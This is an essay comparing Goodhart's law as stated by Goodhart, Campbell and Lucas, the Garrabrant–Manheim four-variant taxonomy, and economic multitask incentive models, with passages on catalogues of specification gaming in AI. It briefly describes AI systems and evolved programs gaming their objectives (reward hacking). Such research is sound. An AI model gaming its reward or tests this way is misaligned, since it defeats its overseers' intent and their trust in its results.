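# What the Goodhart taxonomy added to economics, and whether catalogues of specification gaming needed it

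## The three bodies of work and how to compare them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once they start using it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Economists and other social scientists have studied the effect since. In 2017 and 2018, two researchers interested in AI safety, Scott Garrabrant and David Manheim, divided it into four mechanisms. During the same period, researchers who train and evolve computer programs published collections of programs that had satisfied an objective as written without doing what was intended. It isn't obvious how much the four-part division added to the older work, or whether the collections needed it.

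Judging schools by test scores is an everyday example of the problem. A school system is meant to teach children to read and do mathematics. Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so the system sets a test, and the scores are a decent guide while little depends on them. Once funding or jobs depend on the scores, teachers spend the spring on old test papers. Scores go up, but the increase no longer shows that the children read any better.

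The United States offers a rough way to check, because pupils there sit two kinds of test. State tests have consequences for schools. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that a sample of pupils sit roughly every two years, has far fewer. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found that scores rose faster on state tests than on the national one in several states, a pattern that education researchers call test score inflation. reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared the two kinds of trend from 2009 to 2024. On average, the state trends exceeded the national ones by about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread) in each two-year period. If that continued for a decade on an unchanged test, the gap would reach a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the gap may arise because the two tests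 cover slightly different material, and some may come from coaching or cheating. The two sets of trends still correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, so states that gained more on one test mostly gained more on the other, and the state scores remained useful despite the gap.

### Goal, proxy and pressure

The *goal*, written G, is what the person choosing the measure wants, in this case children who can read and calculate. The *proxy*, written M, is the measurable stand-in for the goal, in this case the test score. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly someone picks options, or changes the world, to raise the proxy. A rule that closes the lowest-scoring tenth of schools puts far more pressure on the score than a league table in the local paper does.

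Pressure can work in two ways. A parent who uses a league table to choose the top school for a child is doing *selection*, which means picking among existing options by their proxy value without changing them. A head teacher who drops music to make room for test practice is doing *intervention*, which means acting on the world to change the proxy's value. The parent may be disappointed, because a school at the very top of a table has probably had some luck as well as good teaching, but the parent's choice doesn't change the teaching. The head teacher can do more harm by weakening the link between scores and learning that made the test worth setting.

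Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, used this contrast as a diagnostic. One of his four kinds of failure can occur when you act to make the proxy high, but not when you only sample from situations where it is already high. His example of the second case is choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs. The choice doesn't affect how well any algorithm performs, so this kind of failure can't arise, though others can.

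### Laws, a taxonomy and catalogues

The oldest of the three bodies of work comes from economics and neighbouring fields. Within a few years in the 1970s, Goodhart wrote about monetary targets, the economist Robert Lucas about forecasting models that break down when policy changes, and the psychologist Donald Campbell about social statistics that people corrupt once decisions depend on them. Later economists built models of the problem. In one of these, the multitask model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure and reward only some of them, so the agent puts less effort into the rest. Scholars of public administration classified how public bodies game their targets. In nearly all of this work, a person or institution with its own interests responds to the measure.

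The four-variant taxonomy started as a post by Garrabrant on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. It proposed that optimizing a proxy can fail to advance the goal through at least four mechanisms. Choosing by a noisy proxy also selects for the noise (*regressional*). The usual relation between proxy and goal may not hold at extreme proxy values (*extremal*). Someone can raise the proxy by means that don't affect the goal (*causal*). Another agent, with its own goal, can exploit the use of the proxy (*adversarial*). The post gave an abstract model, examples and advice on mitigation for each variant. The four examples in its opening summary are about height and basketball, not computers.

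Manheim, who had been writing about problems with metrics since 2016, then expanded the post into a ten-page paper. In MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of March 2018, Garrabrant called the scheme "my taxonomy" and wrote that Manheim had helped to write it up. The paper had a broader aim than the post. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, hoped to clarify failures in economic regulation and public policy as well as in machine learning and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Because the paper covers economics and policy, it makes sense to compare its taxonomy with what scholars in those fields already had.

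The catalogues are collections of documented cases of *specification gaming*, which is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) illustrated the term with a pupil who copies another's homework to earn a reward for doing well on it. The cases come largely from two kinds of research. In evolutionary computation, a *fitness function* scores candidate programs or designs, and the scores determine which of them reproduce. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in that field usually call specification gaming *reward hacking*. In one widely retold case, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) described an evolutionary algorithm meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. It produced a circuit that used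 the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

### Where the taxonomy came from

Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and his taxonomy was part of what MIRI called its agent foundations research. That programme looked for the basic concepts and mathematics people would need to build machines smarter than themselves that reliably served human interests. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) based its founding agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, on the view that testing and intuition would not be enough for such machines, and that their designers would need a formal understanding of why a system should behave well.

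The name "Agent Foundations" came later than the work. In July 2016 MIRI added a note to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explaining that the title would help distinguish this agenda from a second one it was about to pursue in parallel. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) formally placed the four variants in the programme under "robust delegation", the problem of how an agent can hand its goals to a successor more intelligent than itself. (Garrabrant's post uses V for the goal and U for the proxy, while one passage of *Embedded Agency* reverses them.) The team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available.

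The programme behind the taxonomy was theoretical, and Garrabrant was not trying to classify reported accidents. If the variants turn out to be awkward labels for observed cases, that counts against the broader aims of the 2018 paper more than against the original project.

### What the dates can settle

The main events fall in this order:

- 1975 to 1979: Goodhart publishes his remark on monetary control (1975) and Lucas his critique of policy evaluation (1976). Campbell's paper on social indicators circulates from 1976 and reaches a journal three years later, as Campbell (1979), *Assessing the impact of planned social change*.
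- 30 December 2017: Garrabrant posts *Goodhart Taxonomy*.
- 9 March 2018: a large group of researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life release a collection of first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised their makers.
- 13 March 2018: Manheim and Garrabrant release the first version of their paper. They revise it three times, finally in February 2019.
- 2 April 2018: Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, publishes a master list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018).
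- August 2019: Krakovna and her co-author Ramana Kumar connect the four variants to another classification of safety problems, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019).

These dates make some lines of influence impossible. The 2018 paper can't have prompted the evolutionary computation collection, which came out four days earlier. Contributors to the collection could have read Garrabrant's post, but ten weeks is not long to gather and check accounts from many researchers, and the stories had passed between laboratories by word of mouth well before the post appeared. Garrabrant can't have drawn on Krakovna's master list, though he could have known many of the cases that later went into it.

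Krakovna's list is the case where the taxonomy's influence is uncertain. It appeared three months after the post and twenty days after the paper, so she had time to read both, but that only makes influence possible. She certainly knew the Goodhart taxonomy by August 2019, when she and Kumar named it and set out to map it onto a scheme that divides safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Their post is good evidence that a cataloguer found the four variants worth thinking about, but poor evidence that the variants shaped the catalogue, because it came more than a year after the list and mapped them onto a different scheme.

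More generally, dates record only when something became public. Ideas circulate in conversation and on forums long before anyone writes them up properly, and two works may resemble each other because both draw on Goodhart. Influence can also run in the less expected direction, from practitioners to theorists. In 2014, three years before the taxonomy existed, MIRI theorists Soares and Fallenstein opened the main technical section of their agenda with Bird and Layzell's oscillator, as a warning that a search process in the real world may find shortcuts that a simplified model leaves out.

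### What would count as adding, or as needing

An idea can add to earlier work in four ways. It can draw a distinction, for example between the top school's good luck and the head teacher's drilling, which look alike in a table of scores but call for different responses. It can supply a formal statement, which defines quantities and lets us derive results from them, such as how far the chosen school's true quality will fall short of its score on average. It can predict when a proxy will fail, before anyone has seen it fail. Or it can offer a remedy that people weren't already using.

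The baseline for each comparison is what economists, statisticians and policy scholars knew by the end of 2017. A sharp distinction they had already drawn under another name doesn't count as an addition, even if the new name is useful. Bringing a known idea to people who don't read economics journals also has some value, but this test doesn't measure it.

A catalogue may need a theory for some purposes and not others. The compiler might have started collecting cases because of the theory, or might have taken from it the rule for what to include, the categories for sorting the cases, or the explanations of why each case happened. The evidence for any of these consists of citations, acknowledgements, the compilers' own accounts of what they were doing, and the way they arranged the entries.

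A compiler who invokes Goodhart's law is drawing on work from 1975, but is drawing on the 2017 taxonomy only if the catalogue uses one of its four variants or another distinction that first appeared with them. The usual rule for inclusion is that a case must satisfy the stated objective but not the intended one. This rule requires a goal and a proxy that diverge, but it doesn't require sorting the ways they diverge into four types. Krakovna and colleagues could illustrate it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food.

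The remaining test is counterfactual credit, meaning what would be missing today, or would have arrived later, if Garrabrant had never written his post. This is a harder standard than use, because people often cite whatever reference is handy, and a much-cited work may have beaten a near-identical one by a few months. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, wrote that many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency across AI. That may well be right, but it is a claim about uptake. To establish counterfactual credit, one would also have to argue that nobody else would have provided those ideas, at least not for some time.

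The answer can also differ between parts of a contribution. Garrabrant listed regression to the mean and the winner's curse (the tendency of a winning bidder to have overestimated the prize) as examples of his regressional variant. Anyone who knew some statistics could still have found that effect without his post. The post added the grouping with the other three variants, and the value of that grouping depends on what people did with it. The same question applies to the catalogues. Krakovna built her master list largely from lists that other people already kept, so most of its first entries would have survived without her, scattered over several websites.

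All such judgements are rough, because we can't observe what would have happened if the taxonomy had not appeared in 2018. It deserves less credit when others reached the same idea independently, and more when a later author uses one of its distinctions to get a result that the older vocabulary would not have suggested.

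## What Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas each claimed

Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas wrote about different failures, though later writers often treat them as having noticed the same thing in the same decade. Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had watched a forecasting equation stop working. Campbell wanted governments to evaluate social programmes honestly and kept finding that the numbers had become unreliable. Lucas thought his colleagues were using large statistical models for a job the models couldn't do.

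### Goodhart and the demand for money

A central bank that wants to hold down inflation can try to limit the growth of money, meaning cash plus bank deposits. It can't set the amount directly, because most money consists of deposits, which banks create when they lend. By 1970 British economists seemed to have found a way to control it indirectly. They had estimated a money-demand relation, an equation for how much money households and firms choose to hold, given their incomes and the level of interest rates. If the equation was reliable, the Bank of England could forecast incomes, decide how much money it wanted people to hold, and solve for the interest rate at which they would hold that much.

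*Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984, a reprint of the 1975 paper) cited several of these studies, including one Goodhart had co-written. The studies relied largely on figures from the 1950s and 1960s, when the authorities had often restrained credit by capping bank lending. In 1971 the authorities dropped the caps and leaned more on interest rates. Goodhart called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Money grew much faster than the equations implied. Banks could now compete for large deposits, so when the Bank of England raised interest rates, they also paid depositors more, and holding money stayed almost as attractive as before. At times a large firm could borrow from one bank, deposit the money with another at a higher rate and keep the difference. This added to the money stock without anyone spending more.

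At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart made his famous remark that any regularity which statisticians have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was referring to the correlation of money with incomes and interest rates. The central bank wanted to use that correlation to steer the economy. Statisticians could count deposits as accurately in 1973 as in 1968, but the count no longer had the same relation to incomes and interest rates.

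In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account that a central banking blog reposted, Goodhart described the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. He recalled that central banks in several countries had targeted whichever measure of money had the steadiest past relation to incomes. By 1975 the relation had usually broken down worst for the measure they chose, which struck him even though he accepted that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973 and 1974 would have disturbed any such relation.

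This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A central bank that picks the steadiest of several series is partly picking a lucky one, so some of the deterioration would have occurred without any pressure, although luck alone should bring the chosen series down only to the level of the others. The recollection may also include breakdowns that came after the Sydney conference, since West Germany published its first monetary target in late 1974, the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, and Britain waited until 1976. In Britain, the authorities put more weight on the money-demand relation in 1971, but they also deregulated the banks that year, so the equation might have failed even if nobody had tried to use it for control.

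### Campbell's two laws

Campbell's paper is mostly about how to run trustworthy evaluations of public programmes, and it discusses corrupted indicators in only a few pages near the end. There Campbell referred to "two laws", though people now quote them as one. The first is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that heavier use also makes the statistic more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Either effect can occur without the other, since a number can become false while the work behind it goes on as before, or people can distort their work to suit a number that remains accurate.

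Campbell's evidence for the first law begins with Chicago, where vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while almost nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently.

Police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police solve, illustrate both laws. Some departments judged themselves by this rate, and officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which falsified the number, or through plea bargaining. Campbell cited the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's example of a burglar, caught in the act, who could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The use of clearance rates had changed how the courts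 punished people as well as what the statistics showed.

In other cases the numbers were accurate, but the targets still distorted the work. When a government employment office rated its staff by how many cases they handled, the staff rushed interviews and placed people badly. When it rated them by placements, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Soviet factories with a target for total weight made their heaviest product, such as the largest nails, and factories with a target for the number of items made the smallest. In Vietnam the American military introduced the "body count" because it was more conservative and easier to check than earlier estimates of enemy casualties. Commanders then came under pressure to produce bodies, and Campbell connected that pressure to the massacre of civilians at My Lai.

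Campbell's education cases come closest to the modern wording of Goodhart's law. In Texarkana, private contractors whose fees depended on how much pupils' test scores rose taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", they stop being informative and damage the teaching as well. His list of ways to cheat also included a subtler one, reported as rumour, that used regression to the mean. A programme could admit only the children who did worst on a first test. Some of them would have had an unlucky day, so their scores would rise on the second test whatever the programme did.

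Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". He at first limited the laws to the American scene, then took the Soviet literature as a sign that they might hold everywhere. He also named an exception, the cost-of-living index, which seemed relatively immune to distortion although it was already used regularly in government decisions. Heavy use alone therefore can't be enough to ruin an indicator, and Campbell wanted researchers to find out what protected this one. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and he wanted to build that kind of scrutiny into institutions. He also favoured using several imperfect indicators together, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had written about performance measures in 1956, doubted that this would help.

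### Lucas and the disappearing trade-off

In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Their evidence was the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips had shown that, over nearly a century of British data, wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Forecasters built similar equations into their models, then simulated what would happen if a government permanently accepted higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations could provide no useful information about the policy's effects, even if the same models forecast the next few months well.

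He made the argument with output in place of unemployment, the two being closely linked, since firms that produce more usually employ more people. Imagine a producer who sees the price of her own goods go up. If only her price has risen, it pays to produce more. If all prices have risen, it doesn't, because she is no better off relative to anyone else. She can't observe the general price level, so she infers it from her own price and from the inflation she has learned to expect. Averaged over all producers, and when prices drift upward at a steady average rate, this gives:

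output − trend output = k × (inflation − π)

Output is in logarithms, so the left side is roughly a percentage. The symbol π stands for the average rate of inflation, which producers know, and k is the strength of their response to a surprise. The response depends in turn on how erratic prices are:

k = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here β is how readily producers shift their work from one period to another, τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. Where general inflation is erratic, σ² is large, so a producer has good reason to suspect that a rise in her own price is only inflation, and she responds less.

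Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%. In a year when it happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to these years will find that the percentage by which output exceeds trend is (0.5 × inflation) − 1, and will conclude that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output 1% above trend. If the government adopts that policy and producers know about it, expected inflation, π, rises to 4% and output returns to trend. The line becomes (0.5 × inflation) − 2, because its intercept depends on expected inflation. If the policy also makes inflation more erratic, the slope changes too. With τ² and σ² equal at the start, tripling σ² halves k.

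More elaborate statistics wouldn't have corrected the forecasters' error. Economists often added the previous year's inflation to the equation and took the sum of the two coefficients as the long-run trade-off. Lucas showed that if a fraction ρ of each year's inflation carries over into the next, the coefficients sum to k(1 − ρ), which is above zero even though the true long-run trade-off is zero. Most of the major models had failed to support Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps's view that permanent inflation leaves average unemployment unchanged, but on Lucas's account these tests had no bearing on whether that view was right.

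The parameters can also move in the policymaker's favour. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how far a tax credit on equipment would raise investment, assuming that firms expected the credit to last. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that the government offers about one year in six. Firms hurry to buy while they can, so the credit raises the amount of capital they want by roughly 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method would predict. The method's forecast is far too low, even though no target has gone wrong.

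Lucas accepted that forecasters' models worked well over short periods. He thought economists could predict the effects of a policy that followed a stable and well-understood rule, provided they estimated how people's behaviour depends on the rule. He was pessimistic about predicting the effects of unannounced, improvised policy. He claimed little originality and traced the idea to Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight.

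The evidence on how much the Phillips curve's parameters move in practice is mixed. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve sharply changed its policy to bring down American inflation. Blanchard (1984), in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little sign of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, though he did find one on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found large shifts in wage equations around 1914, when countries abandoned the classical gold standard, and in the late 1960s, as the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates broke down. Lucas seems to have been right that the relation can shift with policy, but a forecaster might be able to ignore this for a few years.

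### How a regularity became a measure

The sentence most people know as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. In *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the spread of auditing in British universities, Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited Hoskin (1996), who gave the law in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Hoskin considered accountability a modern invention and thought the law followed inevitably from it.

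The slogan is easier to remember than Goodhart's original and applies to far more things, but it leaves out most of what he specified. He was describing a relation between two quantities, and the slogan mentions only one. The money stock never stopped being a good measure of money. Goodhart's regularity breaks down under pressure, which comes in degrees, whereas in the slogan a measure either is a target or isn't. The slogan also omits his qualifier "will tend to" and the controller who applies the pressure.

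Strathern's example shows how far the meaning had moved. She observed that the more students and universities come to expect an upper second-class degree, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. This would be true even if every student had worked harder and earned the grade, with no estimated relation collapsing and nobody corrupting anything. The grade might still accurately record what each student knew, and it would fail only as a way of ranking them.

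The slogan also omits Campbell's second law, since a measure can go bad without harming the activity it measures. Strathern's paper makes a similar point, arguing that auditing takes on a life of its own and endangers what it audits, but people quote the slogan without the rest of the paper. Goodhart didn't seem to mind, and in *Goodhart's law* he presented her version as a restatement of the same concept.

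### Who came first

In 2018 Jeffery Rodamar, of the US Department of Education, argued in the magazine *Significance* that Campbell had the idea before Goodhart, with formulations going back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant cited the article and called Campbell's precedence arguable. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), Manheim went slightly further, writing that Campbell "seems to have discovered the concept first".

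Campbell's 1976 paper gives Rodamar some support. It cites Campbell's own 1971 work for the comparison between social indicators and votes, and Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. If that version already contained the two laws, Campbell preceded Goodhart even though his paper was published later.

The underlying observation is older than either of them. Campbell took his Soviet examples from books published in 1954 and 1957, and he credited the employment office example to the sociologist Peter Blau. Jerome Ravetz, in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), discussed how skilled people can meet the formal requirements of a subtle task while serving their own ends, though he didn't state a law about measures.

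Who came first depends on the claim. Campbell has a good case for priority on the corruption of social indicators, at least as a general law. He wasn't writing about the collapse of an estimated relation when policymakers try to exploit it, so priority on that claim is between Goodhart and Lucas. Manheim called Goodhart's point a precursor to the Lucas critique, and the publication dates fit. But the newest dated works in Lucas's bibliography are from 1973, which suggests that he had written most of the paper well before the Sydney conference.

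### Three failures in one school system

The differences between the three claims are easiest to see in a single example. Suppose an education ministry notices that districts with high test scores also have high adult earnings, and decides to raise earnings by raising scores. Schools comply honestly and add hours in the tested subjects. Scores go up but earnings don't, because in the old data both depended largely on how well off the parents were. This is the failure Goodhart described, in which trying to use a correlation breaks it, even if nobody cheats.

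Campbell would focus on the teachers. Because something they care about depends on the test score, they drill old papers and perhaps change answers on a few answer sheets. This worsens their pupils' education and makes the score a less accurate measure of it. Cheating is common in Campbell's cases, but his law doesn't require it. The employment officers who hurried through their interviews, for example, were doing what their rating rewarded.

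To illustrate Lucas's claim, suppose the ministry wants to know how much extra lessons improve reading. When a few schools ran them for a single term, reading improved by five points. When the ministry makes the lessons permanent everywhere, reading improves by only two, because parents who kept paying for private tutors during the trial now stop, knowing they can count on the lessons. The five-point figure in the ministry's model was correct under the old policy, but it no longer holds because parents sensibly changed their plans under the new one. The ministry could have made this mistake even if it had measured reading ability perfectly, without a proxy.

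Goodhart thought his law contained the core of the Lucas critique and was more general, because the authorities also respond to a target. Once they announce one, they want to be able to claim success, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when they notice banks manipulating the figures. Ignoring manipulation is close to what Campbell described. Real episodes often involve more than one of these failures.

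### The footnote and the promised paper

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledged in their first footnote that their four categories "do not match what was originally discussed", and explained that nobody had laid out the original terms formally. That is fair to Goodhart and Campbell, who wrote a sentence or two each, but wrong about the Lucas critique, which the same footnote includes. Lucas gave an explicit model that anyone can use to calculate how much an equation will change when policy changes.

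They also promised a separate paper on how the older formulations relate to the four categories. It is unclear whether that paper appeared. The closest match is Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, which contrasts Campbell, as a social scientist studying how people exploit metrics, with Goodhart, as an economist noting that inferences break down when the rules change. But Manheim gave the comparison only a few sentences before turning to the design of better metrics, and he classified the problems with metrics differently from the taxonomy. His paper is also dated November 2018, yet the final revision of the taxonomy, three months later, still described the promised paper as forthcoming.

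Readers therefore have to infer from the British episode which variant Goodhart himself described. The Bank of England intervened and the commercial banks responded, so the best candidates are the causal and adversarial variants. Which of the two fits better depends on whether a bank competing for deposits counts as an adversary.

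## Models and typologies of gaming in economics and public administration

Economists use the neutral term *agent* for a party like the competing banks, which follows its own interests without necessarily meaning any harm. A *principal*, such as an employer, wants something from the agent but can't observe everything the agent does, so the principal ties the agent's pay to some measure of performance. By the early 1990s economists had used this set-up to work out when a measure will misdirect an agent and how strongly to tie pay to that measure. Social scientists therefore had models of the problem before 2018, though these models covered only some of the ways a proxy can fail.

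### Paying for one part of a job

Early models of this kind gave the agent a single task. The more pay depends on output, the harder the agent works. But output also depends on luck, so the employer has to compensate the agent for the risk. The best contract balances the extra effort against this risk. On this account performance pay should be very common, yet many employers paid fixed wages even where they had good measures of output.

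Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who has several tasks. One of their examples was the American argument over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The opponents preferred a fixed salary, and the paper gives conditions under which they are right.

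In their model, the agent divides effort among tasks, and each extra unit of effort costs the agent more than the last. The efforts benefit the principal, who may never observe the benefit itself, and also produce noisy measurements of performance. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a set rate for each unit of measured performance. The best contract maximizes the principal's benefit minus the agent's costs of effort and of bearing risk, given that the agent chooses efforts in its own interest.

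Their starkest result concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless to the owner if the builder neglects these entirely. An hour on one task tires the builder as much as an hour on another. The builder likes working up to a point, and for a fixed fee will work that much and divide the time as the owner asks.

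If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, only hours spent on speed earn money, so the builder spends none on care and the owner gets nothing of value. A penalty for speed doesn't help either, because the builder then ignores the deadline and works less overall. The fixed fee is the best of these contracts, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this might explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

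This result needs strong assumptions. If the tasks are less interchangeable, or if some neglect of care is tolerable, a small bonus may be worthwhile. For a teacher with one measured task (basic skills) and one that nobody can measure (higher-order thinking), the best rate of pay on the test is proportional to:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra work on basic skills adds to the cost of further effort on thinking skills, and C₂₂ is how much extra work on thinking skills adds to it. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, possibly even negative. If they support each other, perhaps because it is easier to teach fluent readers to argue, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than it would if it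 cared only about basic skills. The right bonus for the same test could therefore be large in one school and zero in another, which nobody could work out from the slogan that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived remedies that don't change the measure. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and use strong incentives only in the first. It can also restrict outside activities that compete for an employee's attention, which matters most when the employer can't measure the main work well. More recently, Chaigneau (2026) found that firms do best to hire managers who personally favour the poorly measured parts of the job, because the firm can then reward the measured parts strongly without the manager neglecting the others.

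### A measure that rewards the wrong effort

The builder's bonus fails because it leaves out something the owner wants. A measure can also reward effort that the employer doesn't want. In George Baker's 1992 model of imperfect measures, the agent misallocates effort across different circumstances because the employer can't tell which circumstances the agent faced. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker described performance measures by two parameters. *Distortion* is how far the efforts that raise the measure differ from those that serve the goal. *Risk* is how far the measure depends on things outside the agent's control.

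Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gave a version simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a teacher can put effort a₁ into teaching reading and effort a₂ into drilling test tricks, such as ruling out wrong multiple-choice answers. The total cost of effort is (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The goal, G, is a₁, but the measure, M, is a₁ + a₂, since both activities raise scores. The school pays b for each unit of M.

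The teacher adds effort to each activity until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. With this cost function, the cost of one more unit equals the effort already in that activity, so the teacher sets both a₁ and a₂ to b. The measure is then 2b, the goal is b and the cost of effort is b². The school covers that cost, because nobody would take the job for less, so the arrangement is worth b − b².

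| Pay rate b | Measure M | Goal G | Cost of effort | Value net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

If the school could pay for reading alone, the teacher would set a₁ to 1 and a₂ to zero, and the net value would be 0.5. With this measure, the highest net value the school can get is 0.25, at a pay rate b of 0.5. Up to that rate, stronger optimization of the measure raises the net value. Beyond it, scores keep rising but the net value falls, and when b exceeds 1 the school would be better off without the teacher.

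In this example, the teaching of reading rises with every increase in b. The loss comes entirely from the growing cost of effort, half of which goes into drilling, so the goal itself gets worse only if it includes that cost. The builder's tasks, by contrast, compete, so the bonus directly reduces care. Gibbons pointed out that the simple cost function rules out this kind of competition.

For other weights, write G as f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and M as g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The best pay rate is:

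b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (length of f / length of g) × cos θ

f and g are arrows with coordinates (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. The measure rewards the right mix of effort if the arrows point the same way. If they are at right angles, the measure is useless and the best pay rate is zero. In the school example, f is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1), so the angle is 45 degrees and b* is 0.5.

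Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that if the agent doesn't mind risk, the square of this cosine is the share of the ideal value that the best contract can recover. For the school, that share is one half (0.25 out of 0.5 in the table). The result holds only when the activities are independent and equally hard for the agent. When Budde kept the same two arrows but assumed that effort on one activity makes the other easier, the share rose to three quarters. A measure's distortion therefore can't be calculated from the measure and the goal alone, because it also depends on the agent.

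### Correlation, noise and manipulation

A measure is valuable if paying for it leads to valuable actions. Gibbons credited Baker with using this model to explain why it is a mistake to judge a measure by how well it correlates with the goal, as people often do. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may move together because both rise in a boom. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose pay depends on them has reason to neglect the long run. The education ministry that hoped to raise adult earnings by raising test scores made the same kind of mistake.

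The models also show when the reason for a proxy's failure matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that if the agent manipulates the measure, the cost of manipulation can be set so that the best incentives are exactly the same as with random error. The school example illustrates this if the teacher no longer drills for the test, but scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk. In Gibbons's single-task model, the arrangement is then worth b − b²/2 − (rσ²)b²/2, where r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If rσ² equals 1, this is b − b² again.

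A school can decide how strongly to reward scores without knowing whether its problem is noise or drilling, but it needs to know which one it has to improve the test. A longer test would average out some of the noise but wouldn't stop the drilling. Baker's two parameters separate these problems, so economists had already drawn this distinction. In these models, though, noise does harm only by making pay risky. The school doesn't use the scores to pick the best teacher, so it can't pick a lucky one by mistake.

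### How well the models fit

Holmstrom and Milgrom cited some evidence from existing studies of firms. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. The model can explain the difference. Because franchisees own the long-term value of the business, strong rewards for current sales are less likely to make them run it down. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff when they found it hard to measure an individual's sales, and this difficulty predicted their choice better than anything else the researchers tested.

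These patterns fit the model, but they were known before Holmstrom and Milgrom built it, and other explanations are possible. Gibbons also discussed Edward Lazear's study of a firm that installed car windscreens. When the firm switched from salaries to piece rates, output rose, both because people worked harder and because the job attracted more productive workers. Gibbons cautioned that not every job is so narrow or so easy to monitor. The multitask model is consistent with Lazear's finding, since strong incentives do little harm where the measure covers nearly everything the employer wants.

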